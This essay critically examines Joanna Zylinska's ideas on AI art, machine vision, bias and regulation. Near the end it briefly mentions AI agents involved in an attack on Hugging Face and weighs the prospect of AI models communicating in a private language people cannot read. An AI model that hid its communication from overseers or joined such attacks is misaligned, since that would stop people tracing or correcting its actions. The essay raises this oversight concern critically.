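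Zylinska's new defence doesn't fully answer her earlier criticism. In 2020 she already knew that these images act on the body, and that worried her. Showing that an installation moves people, physically and emotionally, doesn't show that it does them any good. She leaves room for this doubt in the abstract, where she calls the promise that AI might "make us feel alive" both seductive and troubling, and asks about environmental harm and who belongs to the "us".

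Other writers have been more critical of Anadol. Pepi's *I encountered the terror of never finding anything* uses Anadol's installation at the Museum of Modern Art in New York to argue that AI art is hollow. Lossin's critical essay *Value in, garbage out* (2025) opens with *Winds of Yawanawa*, for which Anadol combined rainforest data with drawings by Yawanawa artists from Brazil to produce 1,000 AI-generated works. These were offered for sale as NFTs, digital certificates of ownership, with the stated aim of protecting the Amazon.

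The criticism most relevant to Zylinska's view concerns *Echoes of the Earth*, which ran at the Serpentine in London from February to April 2024. Anadol filled the gallery with light, sound and scent, and promised in designboom's *'this AI model will be the voice of nature'* that the model would speak for the natural world. As the title of *AI art and the foreclosure of ecological agency* indicates, Zeilinger and Johns (2025) object that such art shuts off people's ability to act. A visitor could therefore leave feeling close to nature but no more able to protect it, which is compatible with everything Zylinska says about sensation.

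The objection also comes from people close to her. The chapter is in *Vectoral Agents*, a collection co-edited by Claudio Celis Bueno, who was one of her interviewers in 2021. The editors share her belief that technology shapes humans from the start. The Serpentine is a partner in her Creative AI Lab. Critical posthumanism is evidently compatible with either a good or a bad opinion of Anadol.

Anadol answers concerns about energy by saying that his 2025 exhibition in Bilbao used only as much as charging four smartphones for a year, according to Berlin Art Link's *Techno-Reveries* (2025). The reviewer was impressed but replied that process alone can't set an ethical standard. The figure presumably leaves out the equipment in the room, since four phones use perhaps 20 or 30 kilowatt-hours a year and a large gallery projector can use that much in a few days.

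### Repetition and a new proof

Zylinska was criticising style-transfer pictures when she said that AI creativity repeats the same, and the criticism fits them. It would now be false as a claim about AI in general, and mathematics gives the clearest counterexample. In August 2026, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new results on how hard it is to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers by multiplying and adding its entries.

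On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI went much further and released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The permanent closely resembles another quantity, the determinant, which a computer can find quickly even for a large table. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut: the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it is not bounded by any polynomial in the size of the table, such as its cube. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so the first of these proofs could not have been copied from an earlier one.

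The proofs are new and valuable, so they meet two of the three criteria in Boden's definition of creativity as producing things that are "new, surprising, and valuable". They don't show that the models worked alone from nothing, since people posed the problem, built the mathematics around it and decided that it mattered. This broadly fits Zylinska's account of creativity. People could also check the answer with a program, which they can't do when judging whether a portrait was worth making. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, which checks each logical step.

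It is less clear whether the proofs are creative in the transformational sense that Zylinska took from Boden. That depends on whether their methods change how people do mathematics, and by early December mathematicians had had the proofs for less than two weeks.

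## Machine vision, responsibility and regulation

Most photographs now have no human viewer, a point Zylinska takes from the artist Trevor Paglen. A traffic camera reads a number plate, a phone checks its owner's face, and usually nobody sees either picture. Zylinska calls such images "nonhuman photography", a term she explained to fellow artist Novitskova in their conversation *Loser Images* (2022). Some photographs are not *of* people, such as a picture of an empty landscape. Some are not *by* people, because a security camera or a telescope takes them without anyone pressing a button. Others are not *for* people, such as a QR code, which people can't read without a phone.

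In Zylinska and Vertedor (2023), Zylinska explains that the term "nonhuman" doesn't mean that no humans are involved, since somebody had to put up the security camera. She also thinks photography was partly nonhuman from the start. In *The Liberation of the I/Eye*, a public lecture she gave at King's while finishing *Nonhuman Photography*, she used the example of Nicéphore Niépce's view from his window, often called the first photograph. The exposure took eight hours, so the sun crossed the sky and lit the buildings from both sides, which no eye could see. Zylinska gave the lecture with a small camera on her chest that photographed the audience at intervals.

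Zylinska extends the idea of photography without a photographer to fossils and suntans, which she calls forms of proto-photography. This makes the idea much less useful, because a suntan and a QR code have little in common except that neither needs a photographer. Machine vision is new in that a picture can trigger an action with nobody in between, such as lifting a barrier or braking a car. In *The Perception Machine*, Zylinska calls images "operational" if they do something in a network, whether or not they mean anything to a person.

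Zylinska told Vertedor that the perception machine is a metaphor for a condition in which people constantly see and are seen, including by "mechanical eyes". In the book it covers the body's own senses, the cameras and networks, and the social order around them. These mix in an ordinary phone. Google's Pixel 3, for example, combined 15 frames, captured before and after the user pressed the button, into one picture. Zylinska told Pacovský that it is now impossible to take an unprocessed photograph. The metaphor is useful for showing such connections but little help in assigning blame, because a regulator can inspect a phone company or a police database but can hardly inspect a machine that includes everybody's eyes.

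### Marr, Gibson and a robot arm

Engineers use "machine vision" in a much narrower sense, to mean software that extracts information from images so that a machine can do a job that normally needs sight, such as spotting faulty parts or steering a car. Zylinska told Novitskova that she found it fascinating and disappointing. She said it copies human vision but relies on a very simplified idea of it, as if seeing were only recognising patterns and finding edges. She blames the influence of the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* came out in 1982.

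Marr treated sight as information processing. In his account, the first stage finds sharp changes in light intensity across the image, which often mark the edges of things. Later stages work out how far away the surfaces are and which way they face, and the last produces a description of three-dimensional objects. Zylinska traces the emphasis on edges further back, to a 1959 paper by the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. They showed lightly anaesthetised cats shapes on slides and found that certain brain cells fired rapidly at the edge of the slide but responded little to the shapes themselves. Zylinska considers it important that the experimenters had immobilised the cats' eyes with a drug.

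Zylinska prefers the psychologist James Gibson, who thought of seeing as something a whole animal does while it moves. As someone walks down a street, nearby things slide past faster than distant ones, and new surfaces come into view from behind others. From these changes, the walker can tell both how the street is laid out and how he or she is moving through it. Gibson also thought that animals see what things offer them, for good or ill, such as a ledge to sit on or fall off. On this view, as Zylinska told Novitskova, vision happens "between the eye, the brain and the world".

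The contrast between the engineers' idea of vision and Gibson's is less clean than Zylinska made it sound. She called the engineers' idea "almost two-dimensional", but Marr's process ends in three dimensions, as her own book records. Gibson's account includes edges too. By her summary, people see "edges, layouts, surfaces" and the actions these make possible. Marr admired Gibson's questions but thought Gibson had badly underestimated how hard they were to answer. The real difference between the two views is whether a system could learn to see by processing pictures, without a body that moves around.

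Engineers have also largely stopped building Marr's stages by hand. Since about 2012 most vision systems have been neural networks, which tend to develop edge detectors in their first layers without being programmed to. This supports Marr, since edges are evidently useful. In the book, Zylinska gives these networks some credit for coping with messy data, but she objects that they still assume a world already divided into objects and categories, which the machine only has to pick up. The article in which she first made this criticism was republished in Polish in 2025 as *Poza widzeniem maszynowym*. In it she proposes that perception takes place in the world as much as in the eye or the brain.

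The objection is fair to a network trained on photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "chair". It is less fair to V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta described in 2025. They trained the network on more than a million hours of unlabelled internet video. Parts of each clip were hidden, and the network learned to predict an internal representation of the missing parts rather than their individual pixels. The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, with records of the arms' movements, so that it could learn how a movement changes a scene. Given a picture of the desired result, the system compared the likely outcomes of many possible movements, made the most promising one, took in a new camera image and repeated the process. It was able to pick up and place objects in two laboratories where it had never trained.

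This is quite close to Gibson's loop of moving and looking, and it is entirely computation, so Zylinska can't use Gibson to show that computing is the wrong way to see. The system also needed little movement to learn from, since the great majority of its training came from watching. But a follower of Gibson could point out that the camera stood still beside the arm, and that the researchers had to try several positions by hand before they found one that worked well, whereas an animal can simply move its head.

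Self-driving cars carry their cameras through the world, and every turn changes what the cameras pick up. Zylinska told Pacovský about riding in one in China. A screen translated the images the car used for steering into a three-dimensional model of the street, which she supposed was there to reassure the passenger that the machine could see everything properly.

None of this settles whether the car or the arm has any experience of seeing. Zylinska asks in the book whether machines can see at all. She also told Novitskova that nobody can trace how images or consciousness arise from molecules moving between the eye and the brain. If she is right, the mystery applies to people too, so it can't count against machines in particular.

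### The toy drone

Zylinska approached the subject with more humour in an art magazine, where she told Novitskova about her own attempt to fly a drone. She had noticed how many people, "especially guys", posted drone pictures of beautiful places online, taken from so high up that the world looked like a diagram or a postcard. In December 2020 she bought a mini drone marketed as a fun way to learn to fly, and on Christmas Eve she flew it in a small park in south-west London. It rose to between 2 and 10 metres, took some pictures and flew off on its way down. She found it the next day in another part of the park. The following week it lost a propeller, and she said she had "lost the will to live" by the time she had fitted a new one and found that the drone could no longer take off.

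The pictures were rubbish, but Zylinska decided she liked them. She called them "loser images", related to the artist Hito Steyerl's "poor images", the worn-out copies that circulate on the internet. She suggested that looking for imperfections may be a more ethical way to deal with machines, because perfect aerial views make viewers feel like masters of the globe. She has floaters in her eyes and had eye surgery when she was younger. She doubts that anyone's vision is perfect, and thinks everyone sees in loser images but pretends otherwise.

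It's a good story, and a reader who remembers it will probably notice the pilot behind the next spectacular drone video. But it is limited as a criticism of machine vision, because the pictures from the park went to a person and no software had to recognise anything in them. Zylinska later used machine vision when she gave her failed pictures to Same Energy, a search engine that uses deep learning to find pictures with a similar look and mood. It found enough to fill whole grids, so the algorithm could evidently process bad photographs.

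### "What will our future look like?"

In July 2022 Zylinska put this question to DALL·E 2. The first picture showed a boy and a girl sitting with their backs to the viewer, looking at a landscape she found partly bucolic and partly scary. She said such images often resemble "an Instagram story intercut with a horror film". Novitskova asked whether the answer depended on the question, as with a fortune teller. Zylinska said that of course it did, and compared it to the results of a Google search.

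DALL·E 2 drew on existing pictures, so its image of the two children is better evidence of how people have imagined the future than of what is coming. A second attempt would have produced a different scene, and a single image can't establish what AI images usually look like. But anyone could try the experiment at home, which made it a much easier introduction to the subject than Marr.

Zylinska wanted to conclude more broadly that image-making machines forecast people into the future. She mentioned research in which a computer could predict a worm's movements only a few seconds ahead. In the book, the scene with the ten-second limit comes from the television drama *Devs*, which restages a real project. The book has a better example in Hewlett-Packard, which by 2013 was scoring more than 300,000 workers on how likely they were to quit and sending the scores to their managers. A manager who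 expects somebody to leave may not bother to promote them, which gives them a reason to go. The prediction can then help to make itself true, although no image is involved.

### Hidden photographs and a language for machines

Pacovský asked Zylinska whether the rise of AI had changed her thinking about nonhuman photography. Zylinska first replied that the photographs generative models learn from disappear from view inside the datasets. Photography remains there as "a shadow, a ghost", she said, and she keeps using the word "photography" partly to bring it to light. Many of the pictures were taken by automatic cameras, and some may already have been artificial.

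"Ghost" is about right for most pictures, because a trained model stores numbers that were adjusted using the photographs, not the photographs themselves. But in 2023 Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to reproduce some of its training images almost exactly, mainly ones that appeared many times in the data. The hidden photographs were also the work of photographers, and Zylinska told Vertedor that the unauthorised use of artists' work to train models is a matter for politics and policy.

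She then told Pacovský she found it "interesting" that a nonhuman language might develop within image generators. People would have no access to it, because they can't see inside the models. She said some models might eventually bypass human perception and understanding and communicate in a way "that makes sense to them", but she didn't mention any danger in this.

A safety researcher would probably have asked about it straight away. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could examine how the OpenAI agents had reasoned and worked together. A code that nobody could read would have made that much harder. Private codes of a sort already exist. V-JEPA 2, for example, makes its predictions in strings of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. But a code inside one system is different from a language shared by several, and Zylinska gave no example of the latter. Her curiosity also fits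 poorly with her earlier complaint in the same interview about decisions that people can't challenge, since it is hard to challenge a decision if nobody can follow how the machine reached it.

### Nonhuman and inhumane

A British university asked Zylinska to submit her passport before it would pay her, and used a private company's automated platform to check it. She objected to the "inhumane process of decision making" in which a person can't contest the result, rather than to a machine looking at her photograph. She said that it hardly mattered in her own case whether the system recognised her, but that the same technology is also used for constant surveillance, and that the people it shuts out are usually the most vulnerable.

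In the King's lecture she had described inhumane practices as following a logic of performance and function, without care for the human being as a living person. By that standard, a clerk who refuses to listen is inhumane too, while an automatic check with a quick and fair appeal might be acceptable. The distinction is practical because it gives people something definite to ask for.

Zylinska said there is "no right of appeal", which is too sweeping as a statement of law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018 while Britain was still a member, gave people a right to contest some decisions that a machine makes alone, if these have legal or similarly serious effects. This right is little help to somebody who doesn't know a machine made the decision, and a late payment might not count as serious enough.

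The book gives examples of machine vision going wrong. In 2015 Google's software tagged photographs of Black people as gorillas, and face recognition has had a high rate of false matches for Black women. Zylinska also describes a project by the artists Murad Khan and Shinji Toya, who started with a photograph of a young man whom a commercial program had labelled "Asian". They gradually added facial hair and a cropped haircut until the program labelled him "White". At the point where the label changed, the two images differed by a single pixel. Any program that sorts faces into fixed categories will have such a boundary somewhere, but this one gave a definite answer on both sides of it, even though race is indefinite.

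Zylinska thinks that better data, the obvious remedy for bias, can make things worse, because a face-recognition system that works equally well on everybody is also a more efficient instrument of surveillance. A law that only demands accuracy would not address this problem, since a police force could pass every accuracy test and then use its system to identify everyone at a demonstration. Accuracy still matters a great deal to anyone the police arrest by mistake, and Zylinska agrees that systems should also be unbiased.

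### Box-ticking and the law

Zylinska is scornful of what companies call AI ethics. She told Vertedor that as long as a firm can show it has "considered" bias, representation or hate speech, people regard it as ethical and it can carry on as before, while deeper problems such as injustice and inequality go unexamined. She thinks regulation and policy would work better and would benefit large sections of society. In her view, companies loathe regulation because they associate it with the big state, stifled innovation and lower profits, so they publish "toothless, though nice sounding" principles until somebody tells them to stop. She named the European Union, the US Congress and trade unions as examples of who might do so.

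*Umática* received the interview on 15 December 2023, about a week after negotiators in Brussels had reached a political agreement on the EU's AI Act. Zylinska didn't mention the Act or any other law. She also didn't name a company or quote one of the toothless principles, so her accusation is hard to check, though it will sound familiar to readers of corporate ethics pages. Her claim that companies loathe regulation looks weaker now, since Anthropic's chief executive was among those who asked for the US government's help in "Pacing the Frontier".

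Laws can turn into box-ticking too. If a statute requires a company to assess its product's risks, the company can hire someone to write the assessment and change nothing. Regulation differs from a voluntary code in that an outsider can inspect the product, impose a fine or forbid a use. Zylinska doesn't discuss which of these powers a regulator should have.

At her earlier King's lecture, a woman in the audience described a company whose satellites photographed the whole Earth every 24 hours, and pointed out that US rules on resolution decided whether faces were visible. Zylinska agreed that such rules matter, because they show that different kinds of recording are not equivalent. She added that protest and debate may have to come before policy. Her example was Germany, where so many people had Google blur their homes on Street View that, by her account, the company gave up there. Google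 resumed Street View there in 2023.

### Responsibility without rules

Zylinska's impatience with AI ethics draws on an idea from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. He held that responsibility exists before anyone chooses to take it on, as people do when they make a promise or have a child. Other beings were in the world before each of us, and their existence makes a demand we can't avoid answering, since ignoring somebody is also a response. Zylinska told Novitskova that this responsibility is "contentless". It obliges a person to respond without specifying how, and working that out is a lifelong task. She departs from Levinas by including nonhuman beings among those who make the demand.

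Zylinska therefore refuses to draw up rules for living. Humans have long written lists of ethical rules, she said, but haven't been very good at following them. She told Vertedor that ethics on its own quickly becomes moralism or control. She still wants more regulation, which she sees as a matter for politics. For her, ethics is a relationship between oneself and the world, while politics begins when more than two people are involved and somebody has to make decisions about money, value and who belongs. She told Novitskova that "the most ethical way of dealing with ethical problems" is to bring politics in.

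Regulators could use this idea. If responsibility means having to respond, a company that uses face recognition ought to provide a person who can answer the people it turns away and has the power to change the result. That would have dealt with Zylinska's complaint about the passport. The idea also gives regulators a reason to listen to everyone a system affects, including people who never bought or used it, such as passers-by in front of a camera.

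Levinas's ethics helps much less when demands conflict. Suppose the police want to search a city's cameras for a missing child. The child has a claim on them, and so do the thousands of people whose faces the software will scan, a few of whom it may wrongly identify. Levinas can explain why the official in charge shouldn't feel comfortable with either choice, but not what error rate is acceptable or how long to keep the recordings. A law has to specify both. Zylinska would presumably answer that politics should settle these questions. But then the content of the law has to come from outside this ethics, and when she calls for justice and condemns racism, she is relying on standards that an ethics without content doesn't provide.

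Including nonhuman beings makes the regulator's task even harder. At the King's lecture, someone asked what it might mean to be kind to a camera. Zylinska was wary of choosing one word for the relationship between photographers and their software. She pointed out that a photographer who says "Smile" is instructing people as well as a device. She then turned to Levinas's notion of a "good violence", which for her means keeping harm to a minimum without a code that defines in advance what counts. She didn't say whether the camera could make a demand of its own, or, in the later interviews, whether an AI system could.
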